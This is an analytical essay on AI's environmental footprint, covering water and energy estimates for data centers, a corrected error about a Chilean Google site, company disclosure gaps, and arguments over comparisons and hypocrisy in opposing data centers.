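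Hao (2025) has since explained the mistake. At 169 liters per second, the site would use 5.33 billion liters a year. She divided this by the residents' water use in 2019, which a government document gave as about 5.1 million liters. The document had the wrong unit. The residents used 5.1 million cubic meters, or 5.1 billion liters, so the site would use 1.045 times as much water as they did, not 1,045 times as much.

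Dividing the smaller figure by the population would have exposed the problem. Masley did this in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading* and got about 0.2 liters per person per day, a tenth of what an adult needs to drink. With the right unit, the result is about 160 liters. In a reply that Masley published, Hao says that the numbers had seemed strange to her and that a Chilean colleague had asked the water utility whether it meant cubic meters, but the utility never answered.

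In December 2025, a month after this exchange, Hao announced a correction and thanked Masley for raising the question. In the corrected text, she writes that "the data center could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos". She also corrected the claim that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of water a year by 2027. That figure was for projected withdrawal, and projected consumption in the same study was about a tenth as much. Masley praised her for fixing both.

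Masley and Hao still disagree about whether to use the figure of 169 liters per second, which is the most the company could draw. Masley argues that data centers use far less than their permits allow. A Google site in The Dalles, Oregon, had the same limit and used about a fifth of it, so he expected the Cerrillos site to use around 3.8 million liters a day. Hao prefers the maximum because researchers don't agree on how much to subtract, and because companies can ask for more later. Amazon, for example, asked to raise the limit at three data centers in Spain by 48 percent.

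Semafor's *Chile Google data center gets permit partially revoked* reports that Google gave its own figure after an earlier court fight, and this figure lies between the other two.

| Basis | Million liters a day | Compared with residents' use |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum draw, in the original book | 14.6 | 1,045 times |
| Maximum draw, with the unit corrected | 14.6 | 105 percent |
| Google's figure | 7.6 | 54 percent |
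| Masley's estimate | 3.8 | 27 percent |

If Google's figure is a realistic average, Hao's corrected number is about twice the site's likely water use, and Masley's is about half the likely use. A single data center using half as much water as 88,000 people would still be serious during a years-long drought.

Comparisons with household use also don't show how much pumping the aquifer could sustain, which was the main question in the legal dispute. The site was to draw groundwater from three wells. Regulators approved the project in February 2020, and the municipality and a group of residents challenged it. In February 2022 the developer applied to replace the cooling towers with air-cooled equipment, which would end the use of groundwater. The municipality and all but one of the residents then dropped their claims, according to the ruling by Chile's Segundo Tribunal Ambiental (2024), the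 environmental court in Santiago.

The last claimant won in part. The court held that regulators had not properly ruled out serious harm to the aquifer and ordered them to reassess the project, taking climate change into account, according to Climate Case Chart's *Municipality of Cerrillos v. Evaluation Commission of the Metropolitan Region*. The court judged the original water-cooled design because the regulators had approved that one. Google later halted the project. The residents thus had a sound objection to the first design, and the court accepted it without relying on any claim that the site would use a thousand times their water.

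### Whether corrections get less coverage

Masley sees a pattern in these cases, in which alarming figures get attention and corrections are mostly ignored. For the five-cars figure, he counts 2,730 citations of the 2019 study and 1,613 of the paper that corrected it. He says the media barely covered the correction.

The citation counts are weak evidence. The correction has more than half as many citations as the original despite coming out two years later, so researchers did not ignore it. But many of them probably cite it for its estimates of GPT-3 and other models, and some who cite the 2019 study may do so to criticize it. Masley names media outlets that repeated the figure but doesn't count how many later corrected it.

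Luccioni and colleagues examined 100 news articles that Google News returned in April 2025 for a search on ChatGPT's energy consumption. Of these, 53 said that a query uses 3 Wh or ten times as much energy as a Google search, and another 22 gave a different precise number. Only 5 called for caution or more transparency. Nine repeated the claim about five cars, six years after the original study and four years after the correction.

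This shows that old, high figures persist and that journalists seldom express doubt about them. It doesn't show that journalists treat alarming errors differently from reassuring ones. Luccioni and colleagues describe a reassuring error, the claim that AI could cut the world's emissions by 5 to 10 percent. It comes from a 2021 report by Boston Consulting Group, which based it on experience with clients and published no detailed calculation. Researchers and journalists repeated that figure too, as did a later report that Google commissioned.

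The Hao case also counts against a simple version of Masley's claim, because *WIRED* opened a long article with her error and Masley's part in finding it. Altman's unexplained figure for a ChatGPT query also spread widely and reassured many people.

A proper test would start with a list of errors that overstate AI's environmental impact and errors that understate it, chosen without looking at their coverage. For each error, researchers would count the articles that repeated the figure, how many of their outlets later corrected it, and the new articles that still used it a year after the correction. If 10 percent of outlets corrected each kind of error, corrections would get little coverage in general, but the press would not be biased against AI. Masley's evidence supports the claim about coverage fairly well, but nobody seems to have collected the evidence for the claim about bias.

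### What companies leave out

Developers of AI models disclose less than they used to. Luccioni and colleagues reviewed 754 notable models released between 2010 and early 2025. The share whose developers directly reported energy use or emissions peaked at 10 percent in 2022. By early 2025, most new models came with too little information for outsiders even to estimate either. In May 2025, such models processed 84 percent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models.

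Developers who publish a model for anyone to download don't always disclose its environmental footprint either. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, has more than two million entries, and *Hugging Carbon* (2026) found that fewer than 0.2 percent of them report any footprint. Some of the reported values contradict each other or are plainly wrong.

The largest companies have published more data since 2025, but they choose what to release. Ketan Joshi, in *Big tech's selective disclosure masks AI's real climate impact*, criticizes Altman for giving an average without a method and Google for giving only the median energy of a text prompt, which hides the heaviest uses. Google also left out images and video, although it was promoting its video generator and could evidently have measured the generator's energy use. Joshi argues that per-query figures distract from the companies'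 fast-rising total electricity use. He adds that Anthropic, when pressed for data on its energy use, supplied a post by Masley.

Joshi is right that the median cannot show the total. An average and a breakdown by type of request would have answered his objection. But he goes too far when he says the companies' totals should be shrinking if AI's impact were really close to zero. A company's total can grow while each prompt uses very little, because people can send more prompts or use AI for more demanding tasks.

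Secrecy can be stricter at the local level, where companies often use nondisclosure agreements to hide even basic facts about a planned data center, Undark reports. In 2022, the city of The Dalles fought a months-long legal battle with *The Oregonian* to avoid revealing how much water Google used there, which the city called a trade secret. After the case, Google began publishing its data centers' water use. Masley relied on water data from The Dalles for the Chile estimate he used to show that a critic had exaggerated.

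In July 2026, Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* compared the reporting of the four largest companies, using a ranking by Alex de Vries-Gao of Digiconomist. He ranked them only on how much they disclose.

| Company | Rank | Notable disclosure | Notable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1 | Water used to generate its electricity | Its 2026 report was not yet out |
| Google | Tied for 2 | Detailed energy efficiency | No companywide figure for water efficiency |
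| Microsoft | Tied for 2 | Water and power at individual sites, new in 2026 | No indirect water use |
| Amazon | 4 | The best water efficiency of the four | No total for electricity use |

A company with a high rank or a good figure may still have a large footprint or poor disclosure. Amazon has the best figure for water efficiency, but it doesn't disclose its electricity use, so nobody can tell how much power it uses to save that water. Google argues that a global average for water would hide its efforts to suit each site to local conditions. De Vries-Gao calculates from Google's data that the company would rank last on that average.

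Amazon's sustainability chief, Kara Hurst, told Axios that every company building data centers should disclose its footprint, preferably under a single standard. No such standard exists, and companies have no legal duty to report many of these numbers. In June 2026 the United Nations announced an AI Environmental Transparency Initiative. The next month Secretary-General António Guterres called on technology companies to publish the "full footprint" of their data centers, including carbon, water and land. Boris Gamazaychikov of Sustainable AI Group, who co-wrote *Misinformation by Omission*, doubts that regulation will come soon and expects pressure from the companies' customers to achieve more.

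### Why missing data misleads in both directions

When a company doesn't publish a number, outsiders have to substitute another, such as an upper limit, an old figure or a value from another company. Their choice often determines whether the result looks alarming.

The estimate of 3 Wh per ChatGPT query is an example of how a high figure can arise. Luccioni and colleagues trace it to a 2023 remark by John Hennessy, the chairman of Alphabet, that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. Others took 0.3 Wh, the energy Google gave for a search in a 2009 blog post, and multiplied it by ten. Hennessy had no connection with OpenAI, and the search figure was 14 years old. People repeated the result as a fact about ChatGPT because OpenAI had published nothing better.

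Writers can produce low estimates in the same way, by applying Google's median for text prompts to video and agents because it is one of the few numbers with a published method. Selective publication makes this more likely, since companies have little reason to release their least flattering numbers first.

The same gap in company data can also produce both high and low estimates. Of the four companies, only Meta reports the water used to generate its electricity. In the figures it published in 2025, that was about 24 times its direct use. Guidi and Dominici's figures for large US data centers imply a ratio of about three. Alphabet consumed 10.9 billion gallons directly in 2025, so its indirect use would be about 260 billion gallons by Meta's ratio and about 33 billion by the lower one. De Vries-Gao warns that Meta's ratio may not be typical, and only disclosures from the other companies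 could show whether it is.

Even partial disclosure helps a great deal. *Hugging Carbon* tested its estimates of training emissions by hiding some of the known details about models. 90 percent of the estimates stayed within a factor of about 1.2 when some details were missing, and within a factor of about 2 when almost all were. Epoch AI's defensible range for a query to GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI keeps secret, spans a factor of 40.

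Secrecy also hurts the companies. Luccioni and colleagues argue that exaggerated estimates damage developers' reputations, which makes them even less willing to publish. But a company that thinks an outside estimate is too high can correct it by publishing its own measurement, as Google did for the architecture search. Until it does, the fact that some critics have been wrong by a factor of 88 or 1,000 is not evidence that its own footprint is small.

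## Comparisons with burgers, golf courses and flights

Most people learn little from even an accurate figure for AI's footprint until they can compare it with something familiar. Defenders of AI usually compare it with food, flights or household appliances. These comparisons are useful to a person deciding whether to use a chatbot, but much less so for defending particular data centers or the growth of the whole industry, which people also use them to do.

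### Changes one person can make

Masley's *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment* estimates that a prompt causes 0.28 grams of carbon dioxide emissions, about 1/150,000 of an average American's daily emissions. Masley argues that anyone who wants a smaller footprint should change their diet, travel or heating rather than their use of ChatGPT. The first row of the table below is for someone who sends 20 prompts a day, and the other rows use Masley's examples.

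| Change | Emissions avoided | Equivalent in prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 fewer prompts a day for a year | 2 kg | 7,300 |
| 2,000 fewer prompts a day for a year | 200 kg | 730,000 |
| A vegan diet for a year | 280 kg | 1 million |
| One flight to Europe not taken | 2,800 kg | 10 million |

Masley doesn't show how he calculated the flight figure. Even if the true figure were a third as large, the flight would still equal more than 450 years of 20 prompts a day.

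Masley's estimate of 0.28 grams of emissions per prompt errs in critics' favor by relying on Guidi and colleagues' doubtful finding that data centers' electricity is 48 percent dirtier than average. But it probably understates training, for which he adds only about 0.1 Wh per prompt. On a page of corrections, he accepts that GPT-4 answered perhaps 50 billion prompts rather than 200 billion, which puts its training at 1 Wh per prompt. A prompt would then use 1.3 Wh in total and, at average US grid emissions, cause about 0.5 grams.

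In *Is AI as Bad for the Environment as Everyone Thinks?* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), a July 2026 interview for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, he gives a wider range, saying it would take 200 to 1,000 prompts to raise a person's footprint by 1 percent. The lower number implies about 2 grams per prompt, seven times his earlier estimate. Even at 2 grams each, 20 prompts a day would add only 0.1 percent to an American's emissions.

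Hannah Ritchie, a researcher at Oxford and the website Our World in Data, checked Masley's assumptions and came to the same conclusion. *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT?* starts from 3 grams per query, which she thinks is probably ten times too high. At that rate, ten queries a day would add 11 kg a year, or 0.16 percent of a British person's annual footprint of 7 tons. She writes that people who worry about a few queries while eating beef, heating with gas and driving a petrol car will make no progress on emissions.

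Masley also argues that chatting can lower a person's footprint, because someone reading a chatbot's replies isn't driving or shopping. Whether it does depends on what the person would otherwise have done. The argument also applies only while the AI takes up the user's time, and an agent can run for hours while its user drives or shops.

### What each comparison counts

Bontigui and Patel (2026), in *From Tokens to Burgers*, calculate that Colossus 2, a data center that Elon Musk's xAI is building in Memphis, uses only as much water as 2.5 In-N-Out burger restaurants. They count "blue" water, which comes from rivers, lakes and aquifers, and leave out rain that falls on fields. A double cheeseburger takes 245 gallons, about 95 percent of it for the beef, mostly to irrigate cattle feed. An average restaurant sells the equivalent of 600,000 of these a year, which comes to 147 million gallons.

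The data center estimate assumes 400 megawatts of computing equipment running at 70 percent use. Cooling evaporates 267 million gallons of water a year and flushes away another 66 million. Making the chips adds 13 million gallons a year when spread over five years of use. The total is 346 million gallons a year, equal to the water footprint of 2.4 restaurants.

This comparison is fairer than most burger comparisons, because both sides include the supply chain and exclude rainwater. Many published figures are 650 to 700 gallons per burger, and Bontigui and Patel suspect that these include rainwater. But Colossus 2 is unusual for a data center because it runs on its own simple-cycle gas turbines, which use no water but emit more carbon than efficient gas plants. If it drew its 2.8 billion kWh a year from the grid, it would consume another 1,450 million gallons of water a year, at the 1.95 liters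 per kWh used earlier for US power plants. Its total water use would then equal that of 12 restaurants.

The choice of what to count matters just as much for a single prompt. Here the burger always takes 245 gallons:

| Water counted for the prompt | Water per prompt | Prompts per burger |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling and chips at Colossus 2 | 0.13 ml | 7.3 million |
| On-site cooling, Masley's figure | 0.3 ml | 3.1 million |
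| On-site cooling and power plants, Masley's figure | 2 ml | 460,000 |

The highest result is 16 times the lowest, but even the lowest equals 20 prompts a day for 63 years. Masley's comparison with clothing is less balanced. He says a cotton T-shirt takes 2,600 liters of water, as much as 1.3 million prompts, but figures that large usually include rain that falls on the cotton field. Counting only irrigation would give a smaller number, though probably still hundreds of thousands of prompts.

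The industry often compares data centers' water use with that of golf courses. Molly Taft reports in WIRED (2025) that the leaders of the AI Infrastructure Coalition, an industry group, described data centers' water use as "less than America's golf courses". Masley calculates that US data centers consumed 3 percent as much water as the golf industry in 2023. He counts only water used on site for both, and leaving out power plants removes most of a data center's water footprint but probably little of a golf course's. Including Masley's own estimate for power plants raises data centers' use to between 12 and 15 percent of golf's, and Lawrence Berkeley's higher estimate raises it to more than a third.

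Critics of the golf comparison have made mistakes too. The Next Web's *Kevin O’Leary says data centres use less water than golf courses* accepts that golf uses 4.6 times as much water as data centers today but predicts that data centers will overtake it around 2026 or 2027. The article puts golf's use at 2.08 billion gallons a day, or 759 billion a year, but its forecast uses 425 billion a year for golf and 590 billion for data centers in 2028. Golf would still use more water in 2028 if the forecast used the article's daily figure.

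Comparing data centers with golf courses is most useful within a single region. Arizona has more than 370 golf courses, and WIRED says that an American course can use 100,000 to 2 million gallons of water a day. Even at the low end, Arizona's courses would use 37 million gallons a day, about 15 times as much as its data centers used in 2025. A state official who wants to save water in the near term has good reason to look at golf first.

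### The charge of whataboutism

Doug Belshaw, who worked on a Friends of the Earth report about AI, calls Masley's whole argument whataboutism, meaning it deflects a criticism by pointing to something worse. In *Oh I'm using more energy. I should really try to reduce it*, Belshaw quotes a United Nations warning that AI could need 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic meters of water in 2027. In her book, Hao mistook this same projection of water withdrawals for one of consumption.

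Masley replies that almost everything people do causes some emissions, so nobody can decide what to cut without comparing activities. Even cycling causes some, and telling a worried cyclist to look at flights instead is sensible advice. He proposes calling an activity bad for the environment if the world couldn't avoid the worst of climate change while everyone did it. He thinks using chatbots passes this test. Eating meat would fail it however much people drive, so "eating meat isn't bad because people drive" is whataboutism.

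If 8 billion people each sent 20 prompts a day, at 0.3 Wh each, the prompts would use 17.5 TWh a year, less than 4 percent of what data centers used in 2025. But if everyone used agents as heavily as Hausfather does, the agents would use about 8,800 TWh a year, nearly a third of the world's electricity.

Belshaw's charge fits some other uses of these comparisons better. Kevin O'Leary, an investor and television personality, made the golf comparison while promoting his Stratos data center project near the shrinking Great Salt Lake. Critics object that the project could take water from a lake that can't spare it, and how much water golf courses use in other states has no bearing on that. O'Leary says the cooling system will be a closed loop with no continuous draw of water. If true, that would answer the objection, but experts at Virginia Tech say he hasn't disclosed enough for anyone to check.

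### Personal choices and company decisions

Other critics say talk of personal footprints distracts from what companies do. They point out that oil companies would also rather people worried about their own emissions than about the energy system. Masley answers that he was responding to critics who had made people feel guilty about individual prompts, and that few of them objected to the focus on individuals at the time. He says the industry's total energy use was always the more important question.

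Masley also ranks political action far above lifestyle changes. In one of his examples, Kate joins 499 other people in a campaign that keeps a nuclear plant open for ten more years, and her share of the avoided emissions is 70,000 tons. Bob avoids 0.4 tons by going vegan for a year, and Freddy avoids 0.2 tons by giving up his 2,000 prompts a day. Masley says that local harm from data centers calls for regulation, since a boycott of chatbots would barely change any one site's emissions. The critics who accuse him of distraction largely agree with him on this point.

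Belshaw adds that companies put AI into so many products that people can hardly avoid it. Someone who never opens a chatbot may still get an AI summary with every web search, so companies' decisions determine much of AI's energy use. That is a good argument for regulating companies and a reason not to blame users.

A reader of Ritchie's article made a stronger case for personal restraint. The reader wrote that buying one cheap garment does little harm but signals demand to companies, and that using a chatbot does the same. This could be true even if a prompt uses almost no resources, because companies decide how much to build partly by how many people use their products. Nobody seems to have measured how much construction one more user causes, so the argument gives people a reason to think about their use but doesn't show that giving up chatbots would achieve more than skipping a flight.

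### Why companies need gigawatts

If prompts use so little, it seems strange that companies want data centers that draw a gigawatt. ChatGPT's users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh each, the average power is:

2.5 billion × 0.34 Wh ÷ 24 hours = 35 megawatts

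A one-gigawatt site running at full power could answer 71 billion such messages a day, 28 times as many as ChatGPT received.

*OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026, up from 700 million in mid-2025, and made 1.5 billion images a week. If each user still sends as many messages as in 2025, the total is about 4.3 billion messages a day. Messages per user may have risen, since OpenAI found that people send 50 percent more a day six months after signing up. The table estimates power use under different assumptions, using energy figures from Oviedo and colleagues for longer replies and reasoning models, and from Masley for images.

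| ChatGPT use in November 2026 | Average power |
|---|---|
| 4.3 billion messages a day at 0.34 Wh | 61 megawatts |
| 50 percent more messages at 0.34 Wh | 91 megawatts |
| 4.3 billion messages at 0.73 Wh, to allow for long replies and spare capacity | 130 megawatts |
| 4.3 billion messages at 3.91 Wh, all to reasoning models | 700 megawatts |
| 1.5 billion images a week at 1.22 Wh | 11 megawatts |

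A company also needs extra capacity for busy hours. Still, one gigawatt-scale site could handle the entire average load, even if every message went to a reasoning model. The large AI projects in the IEA's November outlook would together need about 50 gigawatts.

Much of the remaining capacity is for training. Masley puts training at about 40 percent of the energy AI models use in the United States, and cites 310 million kWh for training one version of xAI's Grok. That would power 4.3 billion ordinary ChatGPT messages a day for seven months. Coignion and colleagues estimate AI video's energy use in 2026 at 724 million kWh. That averages 83 megawatts, which is more than all of ChatGPT's text messages use at 0.34 Wh each.

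Agents could use far more electricity than chat prompts. A gigawatt is enough for 4 billion people who each send 20 short prompts a day, but for only 8 million who use agents as heavily as Hausfather. Software can also send requests without anyone typing them. Arthur Clune estimated that AI would need a gigawatt to analyze one frame per second from each of Britain's 10 million security cameras (described in Willison 2025). Each frame would use about 0.03 Wh, a tenth of what a chat prompt uses, but there would be 864 billion frames a day.

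Bontigui and Patel say that one burger takes as much water as 668 years of using Grok 30 times a day. They assume that xAI's Colossus 2 site answers about 28 billion short queries a day, several times ChatGPT's traffic. If xAI uses much of the site to train new models, each query's share of the water will be much larger.

The slogans on both sides mislead because they treat chat as the whole industry. Defenders say a prompt uses as much energy as running a microwave for a second, which is about right but doesn't indicate how much a gigawatt data center will use. Critics cite the electricity use of a giant data center to make people feel guilty about asking a chatbot for a recipe, although such requests take up almost none of its capacity.

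In a better microwave comparison for data centers, Masley imagines one building that holds every microwave in the United States. It would use about 25 million kWh a day, as much as Seattle, and people would be outraged, though the same microwaves bother nobody in millions of separate kitchens. He is right that putting many small uses in one place makes them look worse. But his imaginary building would draw about one gigawatt, so the planned AI projects would need as much power as nearly 50 such buildings.

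### Judging the industry's growth

Jon Bateman, who interviewed Masley for Carnegie in *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), says the main thing he learned from Masley's work is to compare AI with other industries rather than worry about one's own prompts. Masley estimates in his post that AI caused 43 million tons of emissions in 2024, about 0.11 percent of the world's total and 2 percent as much as cement production did.

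That is a good reason for a government seeking large cuts to start with cement, but whether it should approve more data centers depends on the emissions they will add. Masley replies that fast growth alone proves little, since emissions from a fashionable toy can multiply and still be trivial. But AI's emissions are no longer that small. Based on forecasts from Xie and colleagues and the IEA, AI sites could emit roughly 70 to 130 million tons in 2030.

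Masley also says that AI will probably prevent more emissions than data centers cause. He relies on an IEA scenario in which wide use of existing AI applications cuts emissions by 1,400 million tons in 2035, four times what data centers emit in the IEA's main forecast. The IEA says such cuts "could" happen under those conditions, but Masley writes that AI will prevent 4 grams of emissions for every gram data centers cause. The scenario also covers many kinds of AI, so it can't show that a particular data center built for chatbots or video will prevent as many emissions as it causes.

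Masley's own rule is to choose which emissions to cut by how wasteful they are as well as how large. He can ignore waste when judging one person's prompts, because the amounts are tiny even if the answers are useless. But the value of what AI produces matters a great deal when judging an industry that plans to use tens of gigawatts. Taft thinks people who eat burgers without a second thought are angry about AI's water use because they don't believe AI is worth the water. Someone with that view can accept all of Masley's figures for a chat prompt and still oppose building more data centers.

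## Opposing AI's footprint while supporting other large construction

Cutting emissions requires building solar farms, wind farms, power lines and factories on a huge scale. Many people who support this construction also want fewer data centers, and supporters of AI accuse them of hypocrisy. Whether the accusation is fair depends on whether their reasons for opposing data centers also apply to the projects they support.

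### Inconsistent, hypocritical or wrong

A critic can hold inconsistent principles, be a hypocrite, or be wrong about data centers, and any of these can be true without the others.

Suppose a woman opposes a data center because it would cover 500 acres of farmland, but supports a solar farm on the same land. If the loss of farmland is her only reason, her views are inconsistent, and she has to change one of them or name a relevant difference between the projects. She could resolve the inconsistency by opposing the solar farm too, so pointing it out doesn't show that anyone should build the data center. *Data Centers are Radicalizing People Against Clean Energy* describes Save Our Sunsets, an Oklahoma group that warns landowners about solar farms, wind farms, data centers and high-power lines. The group's position is consistent, though anyone who wants lower emissions will think it is wrong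 about the solar farms.

Hypocrisy is a fault in how someone blames other people. Fritz and Miller, in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, imagine Jeff and Kate, who have both cheated on the law school entrance exam. When Jeff reproaches Kate, she asks who he is to blame her. Jeff's cheating doesn't excuse hers, but he lacks what philosophers call standing, the right to blame her for it.

Jeff doesn't lose that right just by cheating. Fritz and Miller define a hypocrite as someone who has broken a rule, is disposed to blame others but not himself for breaking it, and has no justifiable reason for the difference. If Jeff blamed himself just as much, he could reproach Kate. Isserow and Klein also point out that people often act against what they say because they change their minds or give in to weakness. An activist who flies to a climate meeting and feels guilty about it is therefore not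 a hypocrite in this sense.

Fritz and Miller argue that people have the right to blame one another because moral rules apply to all of them equally. A hypocrite exempts himself from the rules, so he rejects that equality and loses his standing to blame. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace starts from the same principle and argues that people who blame others owe it to them to examine their own conduct just as critically. The philosopher Macalester Bell objects that people can learn from a hypocrite's criticism. Fritz and Miller answer that blame can do good even when it comes from someone who had no right to it.

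Most critics of data centers have never built one, so the usual complaint is that they excuse other builders rather than themselves. Fritz and Miller also discuss this kind of exception, using the example of Olivia, who blames herself and everyone else for lying, except Paige, whom she adores. They hold that Olivia loses her standing to blame liars because she has no justifiable reason for the exception. A critic who condemns a data center developer but excuses a railway developer for the same damage, only because he likes trains, is in the same position.

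People who blame erratically, depending on their mood or what is on their mind, keep their standing to criticize because they aren't disposed to favor anyone. Similarly, if critics of AI have never mentioned golf courses, their silence suggests a double standard only if they would still excuse a golf course after learning how much water it uses.

G. A. Cohen's *Casting the First Stone* (2006) opens with an Israeli ambassador who said in 2003 that no grievance could justify deliberately targeting civilians. Cohen asks whether the ambassador was in a position to say so, separately from whether it was true. He discusses two replies that can discredit a critic. The first is that the critic has done something similar, and the second is that the critic helped bring about the act he condemns. A developer could give the second reply to people who use AI heavily but oppose data centers. Robinson Meyer,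 executive editor of the energy news site Heatmap, expects this combination to make the politics of data centers increasingly confusing.

Losing the standing to blame others matters little at a permit hearing, because a resident can ask the council to refuse a data center without blaming anybody. It matters more in private life. Masley told Taft, in the article that Undark republished, that people at parties would ask how he could use ChatGPT when it takes so much energy and water. Someone who asks that while eating a burger without guilt is in a poor position to scold him, though the burger has no bearing on how much energy ChatGPT uses.

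Hypocrisy can still be indirect evidence. Aikin (2008) argues in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy* that the textbook "you too" reply is a fallacy, but that a speaker's conduct can raise doubts about their sincerity or competence, or about whether their proposal is practical. If campaigners against AI found that they couldn't do their jobs without it, that would be some reason to doubt that a ban could work, but not that gas turbines emit carbon dioxide.

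A critic's figures can also be wrong whether or not the critic is consistent. An article on the progressive site Common Dreams says that a data center can use millions of gallons of water a day and that the Phoenix area has more than 90 of them. It concludes that together they use hundreds of millions of gallons a day. The estimate for all of Arizona's data centers in 2025 was about 2.5 million gallons a day, so the article's total is at least 80 times too high.

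### Who holds both views

In his October 2025 post *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?*, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben laments the cancellation of Esmeralda 7, a group of solar projects planned for the Nevada desert with a total capacity of 6.2 gigawatts. He also suggests that AI's main use may be as "a vehicle to give the fossil fuel industry one last reason to expand". He adds that if the country really had to build enormous networks of AI data centers, solar would be "the obvious, cheap, and clean way to do it".

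Those remarks are about fuel, and they are consistent with each other. Solar panels would meet McKibben's objection to the fuel, but he also doubts that AI is worth powering at all. He says it has to "do more than help kids cheat on their homework" and thinks the boom looks increasingly like a bubble.

Julie Bolthouse, director of land use at the Piedmont Environmental Council in Virginia, opposes many of the power lines that utilities plan to build there. "We do need more energy infrastructure to move renewable energy," she told Heatmap. She objects that lines for data centers use up money that could go to solar power and lines for renewables, while "delivering gas and coal from West Virginia and the Ohio River Valley".

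Large environmental groups don't support all energy construction either. In November 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that could speed up construction of solar farms, transmission lines and gas pipelines (Boudreau, 2026, *Senate clears permitting reform after a bitter split among greens*). Boudreau's earlier article, *Why green groups won't endorse the Senate permitting deal* (2026), calls the bill's transmission reforms a clear win for clean energy, but reports that green groups warned its promises of "permit certainty" would favor fossil fuels. The groups were still split in December, according to ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026). A group that supports the transmission lines but opposes the pipelines is judging construction by its effect on emissions, and can judge data centers the same way.

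Moms Clean Air Force, which helped a Wisconsin farming community stop a proposed AI data center, reports that more than 230 consumer and environmental groups asked Congress for "a national moratorium on the approval and construction of new data centers". That wording covers every new data center, regardless of its power source.

Supporters of publicly owned AI computing would also face the charge of inconsistency if they opposed private data centers because of their emissions. The AI Now Institute, a research group highly critical of the industry, avoids this charge because it doubts the public projects too. It calls public investment in AI infrastructure "at best a hedge, and at worst a subsidy" for the companies' risky bets, and warns that the public would keep paying for years.

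### The case made by supporters of building

*The Hypocrisy of the Data Center Backlash* compares the 640 trillion gallons of water a year that animal farming uses with the 37 to 74 billion that US data centers could use by 2028. It concludes that anyone who condemns data centers but won't confront animal farming is only "defending a preference". The post admits that the figures aren't perfectly comparable. The first is global and probably includes rain, while the second covers only the US. Animal farming would use far more water even on a fair comparison, but the argument works only against critics who eat meat or excuse the meat industry, so a vegan could accept it and still oppose data centers.

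People who want more housing and energy can make a better argument, because they can point to projects that the critics themselves want. Their program is often called the abundance agenda, and Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson make the case for it in their 2025 book *Abundance*. Its supporters argue that regulation has made it too hard to build scarce, high-demand things such as homes and power plants. A Heatmap interviewer asked a Virginia environmentalist why anyone who had called for more transmission to help the climate would oppose these lines.

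According to this argument, a clean energy system needs thousands of large projects that change landscapes, cause emissions during construction and annoy neighbors. Climate campaigners tell those neighbors that the wider benefit outweighs the local harm. If they also tell a town that lost farmland or an ugly view is reason enough to refuse a data center, they endorse a rule that would stop solar farms too, and opponents of solar farms will use it.

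Some evidence supports the last step. Heatmap found that Republican and independent voters considered the chance that a data center might require wind or solar farms nearby a convincing reason to oppose it. C3 News Mag, which argues that America "cannot keep treating every major project like an invasion", cites a count of more than 270 contested data centers and 258 contested wind projects, with solar still facing more opposition than either. These figures show that all three face the same kind of local resistance, but not that fights over data centers have caused any solar farm to fail.

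The AI Now Institute replies that the abundance agenda is "a very convenient tool for big AI" to justify using more energy. It says that AI companies use up the available renewable power and that politicians use the supposed urgency of AI to fast-track fossil fuels. The first point has the same weakness as *tu quoque*, because an argument can be convenient for a company and still be sound.

The point about fossil fuels is stronger, because it shows that people who make the charge of inconsistency can be inconsistent themselves. Klein and Thompson want to cut the country's reliance on fossil fuels from 60 percent in 2022 to nearly zero. A supporter of that goal who also welcomes data centers with their own gas turbines has a consistency problem. So does anyone who defends abundance as a way to supply necessities but never asks whether more AI computing is a necessity.

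### Differences that could justify unequal treatment

A critic can answer the charge of inconsistency by naming a real difference between the projects, provided the critic also accepts that difference when it favors a data center. Five such differences are relevant here.

The most obvious difference is in the emissions avoided. A wind farm causes emissions during construction and then replaces power from coal or gas for decades. A data center usually replaces nothing comparable, although some of the software it runs may save energy elsewhere.

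Housing and data centers are harder to compare by need. Everyone needs a home and many uses of AI are easy to give up, but data centers also run software for medicine and research. *The Hypocrisy of the Data Center Backlash* gives the example of a personalized melanoma treatment from Moderna and Merck, which depends on computers to identify the mutations in each patient's tumor. A critic who argues that data centers are less necessary than housing therefore has to say which of their uses are unnecessary.

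People also disagree about who benefits and who pays. According to the Sanford Journal, PJM, the largest regional grid operator in the United States, blames data centers for recent increases in electricity prices. Allison Clements, a former federal energy regulator, told Heatmap that the Senate's permitting bill has strong provisions to keep ordinary customers from paying for new data centers. If those provisions work, critics who object only to higher bills would no longer have a reason to object.

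The tax revenue from a data center may not persuade residents to accept it. Clements describes Hayden, Colorado, a town of 2,300 people whose coal plant is due to close. The plant's property tax pays for more than half of the school system and over three quarters of the fire station's budget. When developers looked for a data center site there, the town still adopted a six-month moratorium. Clements thinks one reason is that data centers create few jobs.

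A data center's location matters because the same cooling system can strain one town's water supply and barely affect another's. It also matters for electricity because a company's clean-energy contract may pay for a wind farm far from the grid that supplies its data center.

Finally, a data center may or may not bring new clean power. Energy analysts call a wind or solar farm "additional" if nobody would have built it without the buyer. The *Common Dreams* article argues that without strong rules requiring such plants, the AI boom will keep increasing fossil fuel use.

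### Four projects compared

The table applies these differences to four hypothetical projects. Each carries or uses 876 million kWh a year, the consumption of a steady 100-megawatt load. The figures leave out construction and are based on assumed emissions of 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh for an efficient gas plant and 640 grams for turbines at the data center.

| Project | Change in emissions, tons a year | Who mainly benefits |
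|---|---|---|
| Power line that brings new wind power and replaces gas | 350,000 lower | Electricity users |
| Private data center with its own gas turbines | 560,000 higher | Its owner and customers |
| Private data center with additional clean power | About zero | Its owner and customers |
| Public AI computing center | Zero to 560,000 higher, depending on its power | Researchers and public agencies |

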